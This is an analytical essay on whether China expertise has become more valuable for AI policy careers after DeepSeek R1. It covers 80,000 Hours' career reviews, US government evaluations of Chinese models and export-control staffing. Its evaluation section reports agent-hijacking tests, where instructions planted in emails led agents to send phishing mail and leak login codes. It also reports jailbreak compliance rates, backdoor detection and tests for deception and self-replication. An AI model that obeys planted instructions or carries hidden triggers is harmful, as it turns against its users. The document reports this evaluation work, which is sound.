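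Much of the rest is word for word the same, including a GDP figure from 2019 and a mention of Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. The estimate of about 100 people is also unchanged, and it was weak to begin with. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10 percent of them worked on China–Western coordination. That makes 100 an upper limit, but 80,000 Hours treats it as an estimate. Its evidence for the percentage was an October 2021 count at two organisations, GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff worked on China-related topics. That is 5 percent, which would give at most 50 people.

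80,000 Hours concludes from this number that, other things being equal, one more person should have a large effect. That follows only if there is work for the person to do. A field can be small because few people want to enter it, or because few organisations will pay people to work in it. The review gives some reason to suspect that posts are scarce. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China staff the research groups on its list can support, and it thinks that leading American and British AI companies may rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China. If ten good candidates apply for one post, the person who gets it adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done.

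### Whether DeepSeek explains the revision

80,000 Hours does not give the narrower gap as a reason to choose this path in its current review. The review mentions DeepSeek only as an employer. DeepSeek is first in the list of Chinese companies where a safety researcher might work, and it is the example of a company that advertises compliance jobs under titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel". The closest the review comes to an argument based on the gap is power transition theory, according to which conflict becomes more likely as a dissatisfied challenger approaches the strength of the dominant country. If the theory is right, a smaller gap makes coordination more necessary and harder. But 80,000 Hours notes that scholars dispute the theory, and the same passage was in the 2022 version.

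Some additions must have come after R1 because they mention later events, such as the safety framework and the Shanghai dialogue of 2025, or the visa China introduced for foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025. The list of Chinese policy institutes is dated 2026. None of these additions concerns how good Chinese models are. DeepSeek's place on the list of employers is harder to date because the company has existed since 2023. R1's fame is the obvious explanation, but even if that is correct, R1 changed the list without changing the rating.

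80,000 Hours would probably have updated its old page on AI careers even without DeepSeek, because it had a new focus on AI and more writers. It announced in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. Its web team then hired three writer-researchers, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025.

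The charity's 2018 advice also counts against a simple link between the gap and the rating. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* is rated "Recommended" and labelled a medium-depth investigation. It calls for up to 10 to 20 people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, to develop significant expertise within a few years. The ratings are not strictly comparable, because the 2018 guide also covers pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Still, 80,000 Hours gave a warmer recommendation years before DeepSeek existed than it did after R1. It already considered China probably the most important country for advanced AI after the United States and Britain, and counted Britain only because DeepMind was there. Given that view, a strong Chinese model was no great surprise and gave little reason to change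 the rating.

### The objections

80,000 Hours also lists several conditions that must all hold for a person to have a large effect, though it doesn't assign them probabilities. The person must be in a position to influence a key decision and have the judgement to improve it. Advanced AI must carry large risks or benefits, and coordination must be possible but not inevitable. 80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all of these conditions will hold, so it expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the path because the impact could be very large in some cases, and because anyone who knows China has good alternatives. A smaller gap doesn't clearly improve these odds, and it could make coordination less likely if two nearly equal rivals each think they would lose more by holding back.

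The review also warns that people can do harm, such as by acting alone where one person's mistake harms everybody. In the model, this makes I negative some of the time. An adviser who improves the outcome by 0.08 in four cases out of five and worsens it by 0.07 in the other has an average effect of 0.05, the value in the invented example. If two cases in five go wrong, the average falls to 0.02. Expertise reduces the number of bad cases, but a sudden rise in demand could draw in people with too little of it.

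Another objection is political. Years spent in China improve the advice a person can give a government, but they may also keep that person out of it. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals can make an American security clearance harder to get. But Matthew Pottinger worked as a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and later became deputy national security adviser. The updated review adds that a law firm noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025. So O may have fallen for some of the people who know China best at about the time R1 made their knowledge look more relevant.

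### Other advice, and what funders want

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, an early 2025 essay that circulated on forums for people worried about AI risk, drew stronger conclusions from DeepSeek than 80,000 Hours did. It estimates that the American lead was roughly 3 to 12 months after R1, compared with the commonly assumed lead of about two years. It concludes that plans which depend on a large American lead are unlikely to work and that an international agreement matters far more than people had thought, though it leaves open whether an agreement had become more likely. It suggests that Trump might be better placed than others to negotiate a binding treaty with China, if he wanted one.

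The essay's range of 3 to 12 months has held up well against later measurements, unlike the two-year figure, which was hearsay. In the model's terms, the essay makes a good case that R is high but barely addresses O, and it doesn't recommend training more China specialists. Its suggestions for people concerned about safety include public communication, jobs at leading AI laboratories and contacts in the Trump administration. DeepSeek was one of several developments behind the argument, along with Trump's return to office and a general shift towards expecting very powerful AI within a few years.

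That shift in expectations is a reason not to start a long period of training. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours defined good knowledge of the area as at least three years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. It estimated that conversational Chinese takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study and that business-level written Chinese takes several years. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI testing body, expects much faster gains in AI in 2027 and 2028. Someone who began three years of preparation in late 2026 would finish in late 2029, after those gains were expected. If there is an even chance that the most important decisions will come before the training ends, the newcomer's value is half that of someone ready now, and 0.0015 in the invented example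 again becomes 0.00075. People who already know China and only need to learn about AI are much less affected.

In an 80,000 Hours video from the autumn of 2026, Luisa Rodriguez made the small gap central to an argument about American policy. She put China's best models only six months behind and attributed much of their progress to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, large-scale copying of American models, and poor security at American companies. She called the size of the gap largely a policy choice because the United States could act on all of this with powers it already has. If she is right, the value of people who can trace chips and detect distillation has risen most. Their success would widen the gap again and make China relevant to fewer decisions. But stricter enforcement would not undo DeepSeek's gains in efficiency, so a return to a lead of years is far from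 certain.

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China and Taiwan on President Biden's National Security Council, told 80,000 Hours that when Chinese texts warn of "extreme loss-of-control risks", they mean losing political control as well as control over AI systems. An American negotiator who understood only the technical meaning would misjudge what Beijing was offering to discuss, and a specialist's advice could prevent that. Gewirtz also said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had influenced Beijing's thinking about AI risk more than any other event in the past year or so. That suggests Chinese leaders became interested in AI risk mainly because they feared an American lead in hacking, not because China was catching up.

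Funders' priorities also indicate where one more person is most valuable. Luke Muehlhauser leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with him, he wants new organisations that evaluate frontier models, investigate AI incidents, check companies' safety claims and hold them accountable. Many of these projects could get substantial funding, but too few people are willing to start them. China specialists are not on the list, though an organisation that evaluates models or investigates incidents might well hire one. A single interview is weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving funds, and the 2018 guide mentions that it had funded several organisations for work in China.

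Even an agreement with China might create more demand for skills other than China expertise. If the two countries agreed to pause training frontier models, each would need to confirm that the other had stopped. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototype tools for this, estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on ways to verify how data centres use their chips. Without such tools, he thinks, the two sides would have to shut data centres down completely. A smaller gap makes that agreement more important to the United States, and the extra person it most needs may be a hardware engineer who has never studied China. But both countries would have to test and trust the equipment, and the engineers would need someone who could find out what their Chinese counterparts would accept.

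## Testing Chinese models: what evaluators found and what knowledge they needed

In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's consent. It depended on Anthropic and OpenAI to test their closed models. To measure those models' full ability, CAISI used versions that have some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

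Such tests had become more urgent because businesses outside China had adopted the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on China, found wide use across the American economy. The use is hard to trace because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot. These examples show that well-known American firms rely on Chinese models, but not how many do, because the committees picked these companies for scrutiny.

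A company that downloads a model may learn little about its dangers from the developer. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to manipulation or safeguards. Z.ai also has no duty to tell the US government what its internal tests found, so officials who want to know have to run the tests themselves.

### The instruction in America's AI Action Plan

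CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it new tasks, including evaluating American and "adversary" AI systems. A month later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". The same list of actions directs federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* reports that the plan called for testing both the capabilities of Chinese models and how closely they follow state narratives.

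Officials had already begun the political evaluation. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported earlier that July that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and comparing the answers with Beijing's positions.

### DeepSeek against four American models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. CAISI tested R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

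The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". His department had commissioned the tests and employed the testers, which is a reason to check the scores as well as the announcement. But in tests from the same year, in which Lutnick had no say, UK AISI also found open-weight models well behind in hacking.

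NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that the comparison counted the full cost of finishing a task, including retries. Seven months later, however, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its American reference model on most benchmarks, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

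CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often the models followed the instructions, but Ticong gives rates for one task, in which R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37 percent of tests, against 4 percent for the American models.

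When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (wording requests to get round a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. This difference matters more to a company that puts the model into a product unmodified than to a determined criminal, who can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing.

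The political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were low. Ticong reports that V3.1 matched misleading party positions in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, then, V3.1 did this only about twice as often as an American model. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the narratives must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

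The last subject was adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. DeepSeek had few users abroad before R1, so almost any success would have produced a large percentage increase. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* offers a more telling comparison, reporting that by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the major American providers combined.

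### Kimi K2 Thinking and the language of the question

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested the model that month and published the results in December. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Area | Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
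|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Science | GPQA | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
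| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

"Modest" is a fair description of most rows, though Kimi gained 14 points on CVE-Bench. Kimi beat GPT-5 by about a point on one mathematics test but trailed it by 34 points on Cybench. The table also helps interpret the September claim that the best American model solved "over 20%" more tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84 percent more.

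Few people were using Kimi. A month after its release, its downloads from Hugging Face were 10 percent of R1's at the same age and less than 5 percent of those for gpt-oss. Gpt-oss, an American model, therefore had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company can serve millions of customers from a single copy, but these numbers give little reason to think that foreign developers were adopting every strong Chinese release.

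The political results depended heavily on language. CAISI scored each model by the share of Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi scored 7 percent in English and was close to uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement that appeared in Chinese. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so these scores can't be compared with those for V3.1.

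### Where knowledge of China improves a test

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation measured performance, and a tester can run them without knowing anything about China. The tester does need to be careful, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. But the prompt was in English, so any engineer who read the model's documentation could have used it. Hijacking tests need no China expertise either, because the tester only has to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

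Testing models on political questions does require knowledge of China, starting with the choice of language. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew 1,200 questions from Chinese-language news. They put each question to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, in the simplified characters of mainland China and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, which produced 7,200 answers. The choice of script affected the answers in an experiment described in Dartmouth's *Student Research Examines Loyalties of Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek rated world leaders on a five-point scale, and it rated Xi Jinping highest when the question was in simplified characters. A good translator could prepare such tests, but would first have to know to include both Chinese scripts.

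Judging the answers is harder. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots whether Taiwan's government had revoked the citizenship of Huang An, a singer who supports Beijing. In English, three of the five repeated the false claim that it had. To mark them wrong, a grader had to know that Taiwanese law does not let the government take citizenship from someone born there unless they renounce it, or find the government's May 2025 statement confirming that Huang was still a citizen. Someone who reads Chinese and follows Taiwanese politics would settle this in minutes, but a grader without that background might not realize the claim needed checking.

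An answer can steer readers without containing a false statement. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* distinguishes censorship, which blocks a topic, from *yulun daoxiang*, the party's policy of steering public opinion through what people get to read. A model trained along these lines might answer a question about Xinjiang willingly and accurately, but mention only roads and schools. A test that counts refusals would miss this omission. In January 2025 the American security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek, and The Washington Times (2025) reported both refusals and propaganda answers. CAISI's talking-point score is better suited to detecting such steering, if whoever writes the talking points knows the party's positions well and can tell them from opinions many people hold independently.

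This is probably the part of the evaluation that most needs a specialist, because an error in the list of talking points affects every model's score. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, developers abroad who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the guidance, so it could reach European users through products without a Chinese name.

A specialist can also help explain a result. The Washington Times describes a 2023 directive that requires Chinese developers to teach their models "core socialist values", and someone who knew of it would have expected R1 to follow the party line on Taiwan or Xinjiang. The directive does not explain why Kimi followed that line in Chinese and largely dropped it in English. Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese because the authorities check Chinese answers. Or Kimi may have learned the party's views from Chinese websites, where they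 are common, without Moonshot intending it. The Dartmouth experiment suggests that training data matters, since DeepSeek also rated Western leaders more warmly in English. A researcher who knew the rules would still need to see how Moonshot trained the model to decide between these explanations.

Knowledge of China can even mislead a tester who doesn't compare Chinese models with others. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, gave DeepSeek more than 400 crisis scenarios and found that it preferred more aggressive responses than GPT-4o did. Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta had similar preferences, so the aggression was probably not Chinese in origin. Without those two models for comparison, an expert on Chinese foreign policy could easily have found a Chinese explanation for it.

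In 2026, CAISI published less of the work that most required specialists. Its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no test of state narratives. The GLM-5.2 report includes a short account of Z.ai's history and finances, which gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, but a general analyst could have written that. The report's security results also suggest that the weaknesses CAISI found in DeepSeek in 2025 were partly specific to DeepSeek and not typical of Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it never refused tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

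Hidden behaviour could create more work for China specialists. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect, and CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors (behaviour that a developer hides in a model so that it appears only under certain conditions). Testers can't try every condition, so someone who knows which organisations, places and phrases matter to Chinese security agencies could suggest where to start. An engineer would still have to design the test and show that the effect was real.

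### What Chinese evaluators test

DeepSeek tests its own models for severe risks, according to one unnamed source cited in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. The newspaper notes that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the findings, so outsiders have to ask someone with inside knowledge, as its reporter did.

Independent Chinese organisations publish more. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a platform in 2025 that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first Chinese platform of its kind to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia released a second version at a Shanghai conference in July 2026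 and announced in a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, worked with Concordia on a framework that sets two limits for each kind of risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model past the yellow line needs stronger protections, and a model past the red line should not be developed or deployed further. In 2025, tests under this framework covered seven areas, including persuasion, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. That result is compatible with CAISI's finding that R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of malicious requests, because a model can comply with a request for help with an attack without being capable enough to cause intolerable harm.

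Both countries' evaluators test models on hacking and biology. The Chinese tests put more weight on whether people could lose control of AI, while CAISI's 2025 tests also covered party narratives, cost and foreign adoption. CAISI's choice of tests suited its purpose, which was to compare a rival's products with American ones. A Beijing organisation could hardly publish a ranking of models by how often they repeat party propaganda. Because the tests and the models differ, the scores can't show which country's evaluators are stricter. Comparing the results requires someone who understands both the methods and the politics behind each list of risks. That person would also be useful if the two governments ever agreed to exchange testing practices.

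The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, no Chinese company was among the top three, but Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), three companies failed: DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. A buyer who avoided Chinese models on safety grounds and chose xAI or Mistral would therefore still have a supplier with a failing grade.

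### Staff and budgets

CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. Several call for some knowledge of China, including assessing adversaries' systems, the use of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and "malign foreign influence". The list does not specify how many people do this work or whether any of them are China specialists.

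The budget limits how many people could work on China. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre gets $10 million a year. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Those people would also have to cover American models, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and technical standards. AP also reported that staff had left and that the centre had no permanent director, after one lasted only days in April and the next resigned within months.

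Agencies can test more Chinese models without creating more posts for people who know China. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists model evaluations among agencies' responses to the plan, but an agency can produce an evaluation with the engineers it already has. CAISI's published tests suggest that its existing engineers could do most of the work. Even the political questions might need only a few weeks of a specialist's time, perhaps borrowed from the State Department, which was already running similar tests.

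Less of this work is now made public. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. CAISI still released its GLM-5.2 assessment in July and, with UK AISI, a preliminary one of Kimi K3. Either the order did not cover Chinese models at first or it took effect late. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The Action Plan's wording, "as appropriate", allows for this. Specialists may still be working on Chinese models inside the government, but outsiders no longer have new reports from which to judge their contribution.

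UK AISI has about eight times as much money by AP's comparison, roughly $80 million a year. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security and public safety. Its testers could have done their 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models without knowing which country each model came from, so a larger budget for such tests could go entirely to engineers.

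## Government demand: more questions about China, and whether there were more posts

Officials cannot determine which chips DeepSeek used to train a model by testing the model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the government got its information.

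Intelligence agencies, export control officials, members of Congress and the people who buy the Pentagon's software all have a reason to ask about DeepSeek's chips. Because they don't all need the same answer, they need more than one kind of specialist.

### Did DeepSeek train on banned chips?

Intelligence analysts have to establish what happened. American chips are a reasonable first guess for any leading Chinese model, since RAND found in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's hardware. It is harder to establish how DeepSeek got them. If the official was right that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, they were most likely smuggled. Nvidia released the Blackwell well after the 2022 export controls, which makes an early stockpile unlikely, and the location rules out a data centre abroad. To check, an analyst might read construction tenders, power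 contracts and ownership records for shell companies, much of it in Chinese, and ask an engineer whether weaker chips could have trained the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, needs something closer to legal proof. To punish a smuggler, it must show who shipped which chip, when, and without what licence. It can restrict DeepSeek itself with less proof by adding the company to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. That requires evidence that DeepSeek has acted against American security interests. A State Department official made such a case in 2025, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, saying that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain chips through shell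 companies in Southeast Asia.

Congress had made its own attempt in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, a number it took from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. It also wrote that tens of thousands of these chips were "currently restricted", which is true but does not show that anyone broke the law. The estimate consists of 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. The A100s predate the restrictions, and the H800s and H20s complied with the rules in force at the time. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, would be hard to explain without smuggling. A member of Congress reading the summary would probably miss this, though someone who knows the dates of the rules would see it quickly.

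The evidence in other parts of the report varied in quality. The committee had Chinese corporate filings showing that a partnership in Ningbo formally owned 99 percent of DeepSeek and that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it through a majority stake in that partnership. It had weaker support for its claim that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline it cites mentions only that the media had linked a fraud case to Nvidia chips.

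The press announcement was worse than the report. The report cites Promptfoo's test, in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on 85 percent of politically sensitive topics. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) changed this to more than 85 percent of DeepSeek's responses. It also misspelled Liang's name. Catching these errors didn't require a China specialist, but they suggest that a careful finding may lose most of its precision when an office wants a headline.

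In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited records showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The help concerned the H800, so the records are better evidence of how DeepSeek became so efficient than of whether it broke the rules. An engineer would learn more from such records than someone who reads Chinese would.

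In December 2025, Congress passed a defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 that names DeepSeek and High-Flyer and bars the Pentagon from using or buying their AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon had 30 days to remove such systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the ban also covers contractors, though the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research.

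A procurement officer therefore has to find out whether a product contains a banned model, whatever chips its developer used. The product's name may not reveal this, as Cursor's use of a Moonshot model shows. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Meta's Llama are hard to classify. A software engineer and a lawyer could settle most such questions. But the ban also covers companies under foreign influence or control, and checking a little-known supplier may require reading Chinese company records.

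### How much official attention R1 attracted

R1 clearly caused some of the new official attention, since Congress named its developer in the law. A separate section of the same act bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems and gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write initial standards, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Other governments had moved faster, and several countries had restricted DeepSeek's app over security concerns by the time of the House committee's report. Italy's data protection authority had blocked it within two weeks of R1's release, on privacy grounds that required little knowledge of Chinese AI.

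The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment is weaker evidence of a change. In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that China aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a structural shift in how Washington framed the rivalry. But Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reported that the 2025 assessment had already described a Chinese strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Beijing had set that target date in 2017.

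The public text on China's AI is also very short. The assessment's section on AI has two sentences about what China is doing and names no Chinese company or model. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, gave the subject one sentence when she presented the assessment to the Senate (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The classified version may contain far more. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into models that Chinese companies keep private.

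Congress also ordered more work. The contents list of the fiscal 2026 intelligence provisions (U.S. Congress, 2025) includes reports on the wealth of Communist Party leaders, the party's influence operations and Chinese investment in Brazilian farming. Writing these reports requires reading Chinese sources but not understanding AI. Another provision, more relevant to AI, calls for a strategy on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies. The defence act also set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, which Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes as a group of senior national security officials. Its members already had jobs, so the committee creates work for their staff but no obvious new posts.

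One unpassed bill, the SCALE Act, would directly require China expertise. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* endorses the bill, which would make American AI chip exports to China depend on China's own production capacity. Officials would have to estimate how many usable chips Huawei and SMIC could make, and revise the estimate as factories improved. An error in either direction would change how many American chips China could buy.

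New Chinese models kept raising questions like these in 2026. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." The quotation appears in a passage about American policy questions, such as whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. It is good evidence that Washington was unsure what to do, but it doesn't show whether any office had hired someone to help it decide.

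### Posts at BIS and elsewhere

Official interest in Chinese chips and models did not lead to a general rise in staff at BIS, where the chip question creates the most work. The post numbers in the table below come from a count by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The 2013 column is calculated from the increases reported in that article. The staff losses come from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026.

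| Part of BIS | Posts, fiscal 2013 | Posts, fiscal 2024 | Losses by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (rules and licences) | 217 | 218 | Nearly a fifth had left |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | – |
| Information and Communications Technology and Services (import restrictions) | 0 | 104 | About half of some 85 staff had left |
| Whole bureau | 403 | 585 | 101 fewer staff, or 19 percent |

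The licensing side had gained only one post in 11 years, a period that included all the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. It was already short of people before DeepSeek became famous and the Trump administration returned. BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, which implies a fall from about 530 to about 430. The figure of 585 is higher because it counts posts, some of which may have been empty.

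Many of those who left were hard to replace. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported in March that Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, had left or was about to. Bloomberg later counted at least 13 departures among senior managers in Export Administration, nine of whom had been at the bureau for a decade or more. The director in charge of semiconductor licences and at least 15 licensing officers left, and an office that worked on country-specific policy was empty. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and had not wanted to change how they worked, which may be true of some of them, but the bureau still lost their expertise.

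Few of these people were strictly China specialists, so the losses are a better measure of the bureau's capacity than of its demand for China expertise. The posts that most clearly required that expertise were those of the export control officers based in China, who check on site how buyers use American goods. Reuters reported that BIS had left these posts vacant.

But BIS also won a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, most of it for hundreds of enforcement jobs, and aimed to have 100 more people in place by July. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes a budget request for 290 special agents, 57 enforcement analysts and 38 engineers who could serve as expert witnesses. The request would also raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. Of these, the analysts and the officers abroad are the most likely to need knowledge of China, while special agents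 need to know how to build a criminal case.

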